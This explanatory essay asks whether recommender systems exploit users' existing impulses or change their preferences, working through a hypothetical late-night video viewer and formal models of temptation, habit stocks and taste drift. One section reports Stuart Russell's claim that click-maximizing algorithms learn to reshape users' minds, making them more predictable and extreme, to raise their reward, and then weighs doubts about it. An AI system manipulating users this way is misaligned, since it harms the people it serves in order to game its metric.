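# Do recommender systems exploit users' impulses or change their preferences?

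## What it means to exploit an impulse and to change a preference

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses what a person sees on a platform, such as the next video, the order of posts in a feed or the products on a shopping page. It usually chooses by predicting how the person will respond. Developers train most current recommenders on clicks, views and similar signals. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), this practice assumes that behavior is a useful proxy for what people want, need or value. Measured use of this kind is usually called engagement, and it includes watch time, session length and return visits as well as clicks.

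A recommender can raise engagement by better targeting temptations a person already has, or by changing what the person wants or values. People arguing about social media often use words like "addictive" and "manipulative" for both, but the two call for different remedies. If the extra use comes from better targeting, showing different items would reverse it right away, whereas a change in the person would outlast the feed that produced it. The distinction also matters in AI safety, which studies how AI systems can cause harm their builders did not intend, because some researchers in the field cite recommenders as an existing example of software that learns to change people in order to raise a metric.

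### One viewer, told two ways

Suppose a viewer watches short videos in bed. In January she watches about forty minutes of them after eleven each night, and by June she watches eighty. Her job, bedtime and phone have not changed.

One possible explanation is that she hasn't changed. She has always had a weakness for clips of people restoring rusty tools, and has always found it hard to stop watching once one has started. In January the recommender had few of her clicks to learn from, and perhaps one in ten of the clips it showed her was a restoration. By June it had five months of data, and one in three was a restoration, most of them shown at the hour when she was too tired to put the phone down. If it had shown her the June selection in January, she would have watched for eighty minutes then too.

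In the other explanation, the June selection would have bored her in January. Months of nightly clips have made her like them, given her a new urge to pick up her phone at eleven, or convinced her that watching them is a decent way to spend an evening. If she were shown the January selection again, she would still watch for well over forty minutes.

The platform's records look the same either way: a line that climbs from forty to eighty.

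Two terms make the difference exact. A menu is the set of items on offer to a user at a given moment. A response rule is how a person would choose from any given menu, including when she would stop. Write M₀ for the January menu and M₁ for the June menu, and R₀ and R₁ for the viewer's response rule in each month. Then R₀(M₀) is forty minutes, R₁(M₁) is eighty, and the rise splits into two parts:

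R₁(M₁) − R₀(M₀) = [R₀(M₁) − R₀(M₀)] + [R₁(M₁) − R₀(M₁)]

The first bracket is the extra minutes the January viewer would have watched with the June menu, and the second is the extra minutes that come from a change in her. An impulse here is a quick pull toward an item that acts whether or not the person, on reflection, wants to follow it. A recommender exploits a fixed impulse when it changes the menu so that the impulse is triggered more often while the response rule stays the same. All forty extra minutes then fall in the first bracket.

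Nobody can observe R₀(M₁) once January is over, but a researcher can restore the old menu in June and measure R₁(M₀). If her watching drops to forty minutes at once, that favors the fixed impulse. If it stays at eighty, she has changed, and the June menu isn't needed to keep her watching that much. Sixty minutes would suggest a mix of fixed impulse and change.

The reset can miss a real change in preference. If the viewer has acquired a taste for something the January menu hardly contained, she would go back to watching forty minutes on that menu even though she has changed. A second test covers this gap by showing the June menu to a newcomer who resembles the viewer as she was in January, and checking whether the newcomer immediately watches for eighty minutes.

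People also change without a recommender. For this reason, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues against treating a person's starting state as the baseline and any departure from it as harm. It is better to compare how she changed with how she would have changed without that recommender, but this requires choosing an alternative. The alternative could be a feed in reverse chronological order, a random feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and the recommender's apparent effect may depend on which is chosen.

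Besides the menu, the viewer's information and account have changed since January. She has learned new things, and her account has new subscriptions, notification settings and viewing history. If these account changes stay in place, the recommender will soon rebuild the June menu. The full definition of a preference change is therefore a change in the response rule, or in what the person endorses on reflection, that remains when the menu, information and account are back as they were.

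### Impulse, taste and value

An example from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, helps explain the second half of that definition. A party guest with a bowl of potato chips within reach soon eats nearly all of them. A host who judges by behavior would refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. In their model, one part of the person is drawn to the next chip, while another has a target number of chips in mind, possibly zero. They treat the second part's preferences as the person's actual ones. In a more recent model, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the reflective side decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive side determines for how long. This fits the late-night viewer rather well, since she means to pick up the phone but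 stays on it longer than the ten minutes she intended.

An endorsed preference is what a person wants on reflection and would choose for herself in advance. If asked at noon how long she wants to watch, the viewer might say thirty minutes. That answer can stay the same while her viewing time doubles, or it can change. "The feed changed her preferences" could therefore mean at least three different things.

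It may mean that an impulse has grown stronger. She reaches for the phone sooner and stops later when offered the same menu as in January, though at noon she still says she wants to watch for only thirty minutes, and she enjoys the clips no more than before. It may mean that her taste has changed, so that she now enjoys restoration clips that used to bore her and picks them when she is rested and in no hurry. Or it may mean that an endorsed value has changed, so that she now thinks eighty minutes of video is a good use of an evening and would set her own limit at that.

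These can occur in any combination, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. We can infer from a longer session on the old menu that something in the response rule changed, but not that her values did.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences more finely, into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Impulses and many tastes would both fall in the first layer. One reason to separate them here is that a person can enjoy something more without being any less able to stop. Their scheme also tracks beliefs about the world separately from preferences, with both changing over time, and that distinction is worth keeping.

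The distinction between exploiting an impulse and changing a preference does not settle what is harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers users into a long video series because people tend to continue with something they have already spent hours on. That bias existed before the recommender, so this is exploitation without preference change, but the users may still be worse off. Conversely, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. They give a large role to meta-preferences, a person's preferences about her own preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommenders should learn and respect these.

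### Hard cases

Suppose the January menu comes back and the viewer watches for seventy minutes a night in the first week, fifty-five in the third and forty by the sixth. Her response rule had changed, since the old menu did not at first produce the old behavior, but the change did not last. Modelers describe this with a habit stock, a running total of past use that raises present desire and fades when use stops. By the definition above, this is a preference change of the stronger-impulse kind that lasted about six weeks. A yes-or-no answer would leave out the rate of decay, which is the most useful part of the finding, and would depend on when the researcher stopped measuring.

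Not every short-lived change in what a person wants can count as a preference change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reports an older list of sources of preference change that includes habit formation, satiation, conditioning, social influence and "visceral factors", which are bodily states such as hunger. If being tired at eleven counted as a preference change, everyone's preferences would change every night. It makes more sense to treat tiredness as one of the conditions already included in the response rule. To check for a preference change, we can then compare how a viewer responds when tired in January with how the same viewer responds when tired in June.

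A harder case is a craving that grows while enjoyment does not. The best-developed account comes from drug research. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that the brain's dopamine systems produce "wanting", the pull of a cue, but not liking, the pleasure of the thing itself. In vulnerable people, repeated and intermittent drug use makes these systems overreact to drug cues, so wanting increases even if liking does not. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking stayed high and stable.

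If a feed did this to the late-night viewer, it would change her in a lasting way, since sensitization in drug users can persist for years after they stop. But only her impulse would change. Her tastes would stay the same, and her endorsed preference might well be to get rid of the impulse. A recommender could therefore both change people and exploit their impulses, by first strengthening an impulse and then exploiting it.

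Robinson and Berridge's evidence also suggests ways the reset could mislead. After heavy drug use, tolerance can mask sensitization for days or weeks, and craving can be higher after a month without the drug than in the first few days. Craving also depends on context. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving on a long flight until it nears its end. A week-long reset in a laboratory might therefore miss a change that would appear once the viewer was back in their bedroom. Vulnerability also varies a great deal between people (of those who try heroin, 25 to 40 percent become addicted), so an average over all users could hide a large change in a few.

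It is uncertain how far any of this applies to feeds. The theory was about drugs, and its later extension to behaviors such as gambling and binge eating rests largely on brain-imaging studies. *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites* (Ihssen and Wadsley, 2021) found that wanting predicted how often people checked the sites and how problematic their use was, while liking did not. Sensitization would produce this pattern, but so would some people starting out with more wanting than others, and a correlation cannot distinguish between the two explanations. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* (2023) found no increase in the desire to use the sites after a week of restriction, which is evidence against a strong short-term withdrawal effect but does not rule out slower processes.

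Suppose that in the spring the recommender showed the viewer a channel she had never heard of. When the January menu is restored, she searches for the channel by name, and her watching stays high. Under the naive reset, this would wrongly count as a changed preference. She only gained information, since she would have watched the channel in January if a friend had mentioned it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same distinction. It separates learning what satisfies you, which produces better informed versions of your old preferences, from a shift in the informed preferences themselves. Such a shift can come from drift, choice or a transforming experience, and the new preferences are no better informed than the old.

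Discovering a taste can be hard to distinguish from forming one, because people often have to try something to learn whether they like it. The first restoration clip may have revealed a taste or begun to create one. The number of exposures gives a rough guide. If one or two clips are enough to bring a newcomer up to the viewer's level of interest, discovery is the likelier explanation, but if it takes fifty, the clips were probably creating the taste.

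In the last case, she gains a taste she is glad to have. The recommender shows her a chess game, then commentaries, then lessons, and by June she plays every weekend. Her preferences have changed by any reasonable test, and she would object to anyone who tried to reverse the change. It is less obvious whose approval should count. Kanwal and Tran judge a history of influence from the standpoint of the person at the end of it. But an influence strong enough to change someone's values may also change her verdict on the influence. Asking in advance avoids that problem but excludes good surprises, since in January she had no wish to play chess. Carroll and colleagues suggest doing both, by asking people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. When the two answers agree, there is little to argue about. Approval that appears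 only afterward deserves more suspicion, and a definition alone will not settle that case.

### The objection that tastes never change

Economists have long had a reason to distrust the idea that preferences change. Dietrich and List (2011) note that in standard models of rational choice, an agent's fundamental preferences are fixed and only the agent's information changes. The boldest defense of this position is Stigler and Becker's (1977) *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people.

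Their method is to relocate the change. People do not want records or concert tickets as such, on this view. They want music appreciation, M, which they produce for themselves out of listening time, t, and a stock of skill, S:

M = M(t, S)

The stock S grows with past listening. As it grows, the listener gets more appreciation from each hour with a record. The same amount of appreciation then takes less time, so the listener consumes more of it. An observer sees a growing love of music, but the underlying utility function, which ranks amounts of appreciation against everything else, has not changed.

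Heroin works the opposite way, because past euphoria depletes the stock and each dose then produces less euphoria. If demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that the user cuts back only a little as its price rises, heroin use rises even as euphoria falls. Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. In their account, it changes what consumers know or believe about a product, "real or fancied", and so changes the effective price of what they get from it.

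The late-night viewer can be described in these terms, as someone whose tastes have stayed the same while her stock of experience has changed. Perhaps she has learned the presenters' habits and running jokes, so an hour of clips now amuses her more than it did. Or perhaps each night's watching dulls the next, and she now needs eighty minutes to get the relief that forty used to give.

Formally, the fixed-taste account succeeds and probably always will, because a theorist can add a hidden stock to explain any behavior. But a stock added for that purpose may be no less ad hoc than the change of taste it replaces. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) tests how much a fixed-taste framework can explain by comparing a model in which all preference change comes from new information with models that allow other sources of change. Stigler and Becker say that their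 thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and rest their case on how fruitful it is.

The dispute matters less than it seems to for the question about recommenders. Exploitation and preference change are defined by what the viewer does when the old menu comes back, how long any difference lasts, and whether she would have chosen it, without reference to a deep utility function. If a change in her stock of viewing experience keeps her at eighty minutes for a year, her response rule has changed, and we can measure how long the change lasts whether or not we call it capital.

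Endorsement is a stronger test of the fixed-taste account, because the account makes predictions about it that could fail. Stigler and Becker hold that someone who takes heroin with accurate foresight of the consequences is better off than if others had prevented it. A viewer who foresees exactly how tonight will go and pays for software to lock her phone at eleven does not fit that claim. The drinkers in Robinson and Berridge's review are also hard for the account to explain. If euphoria had been getting harder to produce, their liking should have fallen as their wanting rose, but it held steady. A defender could posit another stock to cover this, but the theory would then explain less.

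The objection is still a useful caution. Familiarity with a channel's jokes is partly knowledge, partly skill and partly taste. If the viewer still watches for eighty minutes when given the old menu, that finding alone does not show which of the three changed.

### Russell's claim and Freitas-Groff's question

The best-known claim that recommenders change people comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping advanced AI under human control. Russell considers an algorithm designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it presents. He says the algorithm does best by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than by presenting things users already like to click on. A more predictable user is easier to supply with items that get clicks, and so brings in more revenue.

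Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. In Russell's account, the algorithm learns, as any rational agent would, to increase its own reward by modifying its environment, which is the user's mind. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

In terms of menus and response rules, this combines four claims. Exposure changes the user's response rule. The new rule is easier to predict. Easier prediction yields more clicks than serving the old rule well. And because of this gain in clicks, training leads the recommender to favor menus for their effect on the user over time. The late-night viewer in the first version would not be an example, because the viewer's weakness for restoration clips was there all along.

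Zach Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the passage and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system could behave this way, but doubts that systems at the time did. Freitas-Groff argues that making a person more predictable seems hard, and that any gain from it would probably be too small for those algorithms to detect amid the noise in the data and the much larger gain from showing people what they are already inclined to click.

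Freitas-Groff also describes a way of giving users information that could be mistaken for changing their preferences. Introducing a user to an unfamiliar YouTube channel can make her more likely to click on its later videos, so an algorithm has an incentive to make introductions that predictably lead to more watching. A viewer who follows a newly discovered channel through forty episodes has become more predictable and more profitable, but her preferences may not have changed. Russell's claim, as Freitas-Groff reads him, is that algorithms change what people want while their environment, including the information they have, is held constant. Freitas-Groff asks for empirical evidence of that.

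## Models in which the user's desires stay fixed

Freitas-Groff's question is hard to answer partly because people's behavior can change a lot while their desires stay the same. A user can watch for longer every month, regret it, ask for a time limit and eventually delete the app, all without any change in what she wants. Formal models show how fixed desires can produce this pattern. They also provide a baseline, since behavior that follows from fixed desires is no evidence that a recommender has changed what anyone wants.

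### One session, item by item

The most useful of these models comes from Kleinberg and colleagues. In it, a user opens an app and sees a stream of items, one at a time. Two parts of her mind, an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2, determine whether she goes on to the next item. System 1 reacts first. With probability p, an item tempts her, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If the item doesn't tempt her, system 2 decides whether she continues.

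System 2 wants what the user came for and eventually has enough of it. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing. Each item also takes time the user could have spent elsewhere, which is worth W. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until she has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings her v − W more than she would have got elsewhere. In the second phase she is done but still watching, because she can leave only after an item that fails to tempt her. If the last item she wanted doesn't tempt her, she leaves at once and this phase is empty. Otherwise it continues for as long as one tempting item follows another. That comes to p/(1 − p) surplus items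 on average, and each costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding up the phases gives

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides beforehand whether she opens the app at all, taking into account that system 1 will keep her there too long. She doesn't need to know p or q for this, only how much she tends to get out of a visit. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away and the session length is zero.

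### Nine items, for different reasons

Let v = 2 and W = 1, so an item she wants is worth twice as much to her as spending the time elsewhere. At q = 0.8 she wants five items on average.

| p (temptation) | q (lasting interest) | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
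| 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |

As long as q stays at 0.8 and the user keeps coming back, the session's length and her utility add up to ten, because each surplus item makes the session one item longer and lowers her utility by one. She would rather have spent that time elsewhere.

Suppose the platform can only raise p, and tests versions of its feed to see which produces the longest sessions. Each increase in p lengthens the user's sessions until a visit is worth less than nothing to her, at which point she stops visiting. The longest session the platform can get is therefore one from which she gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of q, v and W, provided that she would have used the platform in the absence of temptation. They assume that the company is trying to make its users happy, and it fails because it can measure how long people stay but not what they get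 out of it.

In the table's last row, the items hold her interest for longer and nothing tempts her. She watches nine items and gains nine units. If a platform saw its average session rise from five items to nine, it could not tell from that increase alone whether users were getting nearly twice as much out of a visit as before or a fifth as much.

It also could not tell whether the users had changed. The probability p describes how often a particular feed tempts a particular person. It can rise because the feed has more of the items she always had a weakness for, or because her weakness for the same items has grown, and the formula gives nine in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues consider only changes in the feed. In their model, the platform changes p, q and v by choosing content, and the user stays the same.

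They show, for instance, that if a feed mixes several kinds of content, its p is the average of the p values for each kind, weighted by their shares of the feed. Suppose restoration clips tempt the late-night viewer nine times in ten and other clips three times in ten. When restorations go from a tenth of her feed to a third, p rises from 0.36 to 0.5, though each kind of clip tempts her as often as it did in January.

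The model assumes, rather than shows, that users' desires stay fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that formal models of addiction also include the effect of past consumption on later utility, which theirs leaves out. They name habit formation as a possible major cause of overuse and leave it to future work. The model fits many complaints about social media, but we can't tell from that whether people's desires stay fixed.

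### When longer sessions help and when they hurt

More tempting items may also be better, so temptation is not always bad for users. Suppose that v in the example rises with p, from 2 when p is zero toward 3 as p approaches one. As p increases, sessions get longer and the user's utility at first climbs, from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is about 0.55 and the session is a little over six items long. Beyond that point sessions continue to lengthen but her utility falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the session is more than fourteen items long.

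Engagement can also be a misleading measure when there is no temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. If p stays at zero and a platform replaces items worth 2, with a q of 0.8, with items worth 1.2, with a q of 0.9, the session doubles from five items to ten while utility falls from 5 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content with the longest sessions is not the content that serves users best, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds users' interest for longer while giving them less per item. People may therefore regret some of their time online for reasons that have nothing to do with impulses.

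Other data can separate the two nine-item sessions. A platform could survey users after each session. If nothing tempts the user, every extra item adds a unit of utility, so people should report getting more out of longer sessions. In the session with p at 0.8, a user who watched thirty items got no more out of it on average than one who watched three. The platform could also pause the feed, which gives system 2 a chance to decide. If many people leave at the pause, temptation was probably keeping them there. Long sessions among a shrinking number of users also suggest that the feed is moreish. All of these data can show that temptation keeps people watching, but not whether they were as easy to tempt a year ago.

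### Cues and mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues model temptation as occurring with some probability on each item. Research on drug addiction explains more fully where temptation comes from. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience sensitizes addicts to cues that trigger the mistake, and that addicts understand this and try to manage it.

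In their model, a person is always in either a cold mode, where he chooses what he most prefers, or a hot mode, where he takes the drug whether or not he prefers to. His chance of entering the hot mode depends on how much he has used the drug in the past, the cues he encounters, and how he has chosen to live, such as whether he spends the evening in a bar or at home. He considers this risk when choosing how to live, much as the app user does when deciding whether to open the app.

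In Bernheim and Rangel's *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), the brain has a fast mechanism that forecasts how much pleasure will follow a cue, and slower reasoning that can overrule it. The paper rejects the idea of two competing selves, unlike Kleinberg and colleagues, who give the impulsive part of a person its own preferences. Addictive drugs act directly on the fast mechanism, which then forecasts far more pleasure than the drug delivers. The user acts on this bad forecast, but what he would choose with a good one hasn't changed. Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), which presents an early version of the theory, says that cues matter because of how the brain characterizes the problem, "not because they change the underlying preferences".

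But whether this is a model of fixed desires depends on what has to stay fixed. Past use moves a person up a scale of addictive states, and the higher he is, the more easily a cue sets off the hot mode. The simulations use 51 states, and each week of use has a 5 percent chance of moving him up by one, so a step takes about twenty weeks of steady use. His impulses hardly change in a week, but over several years he comes to feel a stronger impulse at the same bar. His endorsed preferences may not have changed, but his response rule has, and by the definition used here that is a preference change of the stronger-impulse kind.

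The idea in the model most likely to apply to feeds is that a cue can trigger a choice the person would not otherwise make. A notification at eleven at night could be such a cue. The sensitizing part has weaker support, because Bernheim and Rangel base it on drugs acting directly on the dopamine system, with an intensity and persistence that other substances don't match. A video affects the brain only through the experience of watching it. Bernheim and Rangel mention television and internet use only as activities whose status as clinical addictions is disputed.

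### Temptation and enrichment

So far the user has only had to decide whether to continue. On YouTube or Netflix she also has to pick something, and Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model that choice. Every item has two values for a given user: enrichment, which is what she really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the item with the highest score, where

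Score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. She can also pick an outside option such as going to bed, which gets a score in the same way.

When λ = 0.25, a documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 scores 3.5, and going to bed, with enrichment 6 and temptation 2, scores 3. If these are the user's only options, she watches the documentary. If the recommender adds a clip with enrichment 2 and temptation 6, which scores 5, she watches the clip instead, and her enrichment drops from 8 to 2. An added item can lower her enrichment by any amount in this model without changing any of her values, whereas in a standard model of choice it can't hurt her much because she can ignore it.

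Kleinberg and colleagues find something similar when they extend their model to a page of suggested videos. If each thumbnail has a one-in-ten chance of tempting the user, a page of ten will tempt her about 65 percent of the time. With more videos on the page, system 2 has better options but is less likely to make the choice.

Recommending only enriching items doesn't solve the problem. *Recommendation and Temptation* reports that one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a fifteen-hour flight, where there was little else to do. As far as we know, the author's taste in films hadn't changed, but an observer with only the viewing record might have inferred a new interest in historical epics.

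Anwar and colleagues use ratings to tell the two values apart. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. If enrichment has a weight of 0.75 in ratings, the user above would rate the documentary 6.5 and the clip 3, although she chose the clip. A recommender that has both clicks and ratings can use such gaps between them to estimate how tempting each item is. Return visits are another possible signal. According to Anwar and colleagues, *System-2 Recommenders* (2024) treats the probability that a user comes back as a sign of long-term satisfaction. This also makes sense in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where system 2 alone decides whether to open the app.

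Anwar and colleagues then design a recommender that offers whichever item should leave the user with the most enrichment, given what she might do instead. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, it beat recommenders that ranked items by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone. When the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment because it kept users away from something worse. The simulated users were built to follow the model. Another test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to reconstruct which films each user had chosen between, and the choices they scored were again simulated. The results are a reason to think the method would work on people who choose the way the model assumes, but not evidence that people do choose that way.

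### Users who train the algorithm

In these models, users don't consider how their behavior affects the feed. Real users know that the feed responds to them, and some scroll past a video they would enjoy because they don't want fifty more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* examines how far ahead a user must look for skipping such videos to be worthwhile.

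The recommender in this model has two kinds of item, a and b. Item a is more tempting, so everyone who starts on a stays longer than they would on b. Some users get more out of a and others get more out of b. The recommender can't observe which kind of user someone is, so it infers this from what she agrees to engage with. A user who gets more out of b can signal this by refusing a. But a is still worth something to her, so each time she refuses it, she gives up that value now in return for better recommendations later.

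If users who like a are common enough, half-measures don't work and she has to refuse a every time. Write r(a) and r(b) for what she gets from each item, and γ for how much she values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Refusing pays only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

The left side is roughly the number of steps ahead that she takes into account. If b is worth 10 to her and a is worth 5, the threshold is two steps. If a is worth 8, it is five steps, and if a is worth 9, it is ten. She therefore has to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is almost as good as the one she wants. When a is worth 9, refusing it means she gives up 9 once and gains only 1 at each later step, so she has to count many later steps before the gains make up for the loss.

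A user who doesn't look far enough ahead engages with *a* every time, and the recommender keeps supplying it. The paper describes such users as aligned to the algorithm's objective, although they still prefer *b* by the same margin. They engage with *a* because refusing it wouldn't make them better off within the time they consider.

A button that signals disinterest helps the user because she can tell the recommender what she wants without refusing everything else. Suppose pressing it gives her no reward and subtracts 1 from her payoff, and people stay twice as long on a as on b. If a is worth 8 to her and b is worth 10, the button lowers the threshold from five steps to three and a half.

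In this model, clicks are also harder to interpret. In one of its examples, a user wants calm music while working but also loves a certain singer, whose songs are distracting. She rejects the singer's songs at work and listens to them for hours in the evening. The model treats her as a different type of user in each session, with interests that stay fixed during that session. Rejecting the songs at work doesn't mean that she dislikes the singer, or that her tastes have changed by the evening.

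### What fixed desires predict

If a feed only exploits impulses that people already have, some users should quit abruptly. In the worked example, the user watches ten items per visit when p is 5/6 and none if p is any higher. Across a population, the drop in use would be more gradual, because the value of time spent elsewhere differs from person to person. With the same v and q, a user whose time elsewhere is worth 1.5 would leave once p passed 0.625, while one whose time is worth 0.5 would stay until p reached about 0.94.

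The prediction depends on system 2 deciding whether to open the app. Bernheim and Rangel cite figures showing that in 2000, 70 percent of smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 percent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 percent abstained for more than three months. Attempts to quit a feed may fail in the same way if notifications, or videos embedded on other sites, can bring a user back before she has thought about it.

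In this model, people should also want limits. At p = 0.8, a timer that ended the session once the user had had enough would raise her utility from 1 to 5, so she would be willing to give up as much as four items' worth of time to have it. A consumer with a single consistent set of preferences would never give anything up to have fewer options, so the demand for limits that experimenters have measured is good evidence of a conflict within the user. It is weak evidence of how long the conflict has existed, because someone whose impulse had grown over the past year would want the timer just as much. Abrupt quitting has the same weakness, since a growing impulse would push p past the threshold too.

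The timing of a user's response when she gets her old feed back is more informative. If her desires are fixed, she should return to her old behavior immediately. If p goes from 0.8 back to zero, her sessions drop from nine items to five that same night, without cravings or a gradual decline.

An immediate drop in viewing doesn't prove that her desires stayed fixed, because a sensitized person may also respond less once the cues are gone. Bernheim and Rangel point to American veterans who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War. After coming home, they relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, plausibly because they encountered fewer of the cues they associated with the drug. Similarly, if the late-night viewer goes straight back to forty minutes on the January menu, it may be only because that menu lacks the cues that now tempt her.

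## Models and simulations in which exposure changes what users want

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, also discuss soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam, but they explain the addiction by what past use leaves behind in a person, not by the cues around him. They represent this residue as a stock, S. Present consumption, c, adds to the stock and time wears it away:

dS/dt = c − δS

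Here δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption disappear. The stock affects how much a person gets out of consuming the good now. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. A harmful good meets this definition only if past use increases the desire for present use by more than it increases the future harm, which a forward-looking person also considers. They apply the theory to television, work and religion as well as heroin.

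### Build-up and decay

Suppose the late-night viewer's stock gains one point for every minute she watches and loses a tenth of its size each day. On the January menu, she watches for 20 minutes plus one minute for every 20 points of stock. Becker and Murphy's consumer follows such a linear rule when utility is quadratic. She settles at 40 minutes a night with a stock of 400, because the stock then gains and loses 40 points a day. The more appealing June menu raises the fixed part from 20 minutes to 40.

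| Situation | Minutes watched that night |
|---|---|
| January menu, settled | 40 |
| June menu, first night | 60 |
| June menu, after two weeks | 70 |
| June menu, settled | 80 |
| January menu restored, first night | 60 |
| January menu restored, after two weeks | 50 |
| Two weeks without the app, then the January menu | 29 |

Half of the forty extra minutes come from the better menu. They appear on the first night and disappear as soon as the old menu returns. The other half come from the stock and take weeks to build up and to fade. After a complete break (last row), her stock falls to 183, less than half its January level, so at first she watches even less than she did in January. Her viewing then returns to 40 minutes.

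If her taste had changed permanently, she might also watch for 60 minutes on the first night of the restored menu, but she would still watch for 60 minutes two months later, with or without a break. Telling a habit stock from a lasting taste therefore requires measuring her viewing repeatedly or after a break.

The difference is harder to see when the habit is strong. Becker and Murphy show that a person's stock can hold steady at two levels of use, one unstable and one stable. Suppose that on the January menu the viewer's stock tends to shrink if it is below 500 and to grow toward a much higher level if it is above 500. A month ill in bed with her phone could raise it to 600. She would then keep watching heavily after she recovered, with the same menu and underlying utility function as before. A long enough break would still undo the change. Becker and Murphy use this mechanism to explain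 how temporary extreme stress could leave some soldiers permanently addicted.

Becker and Murphy treat preferences as stable, as Stigler and Becker did, even though a growing habit stock is a preference change by the definition used here. They argue that their approach differs in more than language from one in which preferences change or rival selves compete for control. In their theory, someone who expects an addictive good to become more expensive next year cuts back now, because use today would make next year's use more attractive. They also cite an estimate that the 1964 US Surgeon General's report on smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent by 1975. This is good evidence that many smokers consider the future, but they could do so even if their tastes were not stable.

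The theory also implies that strong addictions end only when people quit abruptly, or "cold turkey". The model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which desires are fixed, also predicts abrupt quitting, so a user suddenly deleting an app is consistent with both.

### When the taste itself moves

In Becker and Murphy's model, past use makes a person want more or less of a single good. A feed offers thousands of items, so a model of changing taste also has to specify the direction that taste moves. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, describe each item by a list of numbers, the vector v, which might record how much sport or comedy it contains. A second vector of the same length, π, describes the user's taste, and she rates an item highly when the two vectors point the same way. The paper gives equations for three effects from psychology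 that could change π.

The simplest is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often:

new π = π + γ(v − π)

If γ is 0.1, each showing of an item closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the user's taste and the item. Ten showings close about 65 percent of the original gap and twenty-two close about 90 percent, whether or not the user liked the item at first. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people repeatedly viewed pictures of invented products. Each extra exposure raised their ratings of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points.

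In operant conditioning, the user's taste moves toward an item that is better than she expected and away from one that is worse, and bigger surprises cause bigger moves. Her expectation is a running average of her past ratings, with recent ones counting most. In hedonic adaptation, her taste drifts back to a fixed baseline whatever the recommender shows her. One study behind the hedonic adaptation equation asked people how happy they were with a song while it played, and their answers fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute.

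These equations predict different effects from a reset. Under mere exposure, the viewer's new taste would survive a break from the app, because it changes only when she sees other items. Returning to the January menu would gradually reverse the change the June menu caused. Under hedonic adaptation, she would return to her baseline on either menu.

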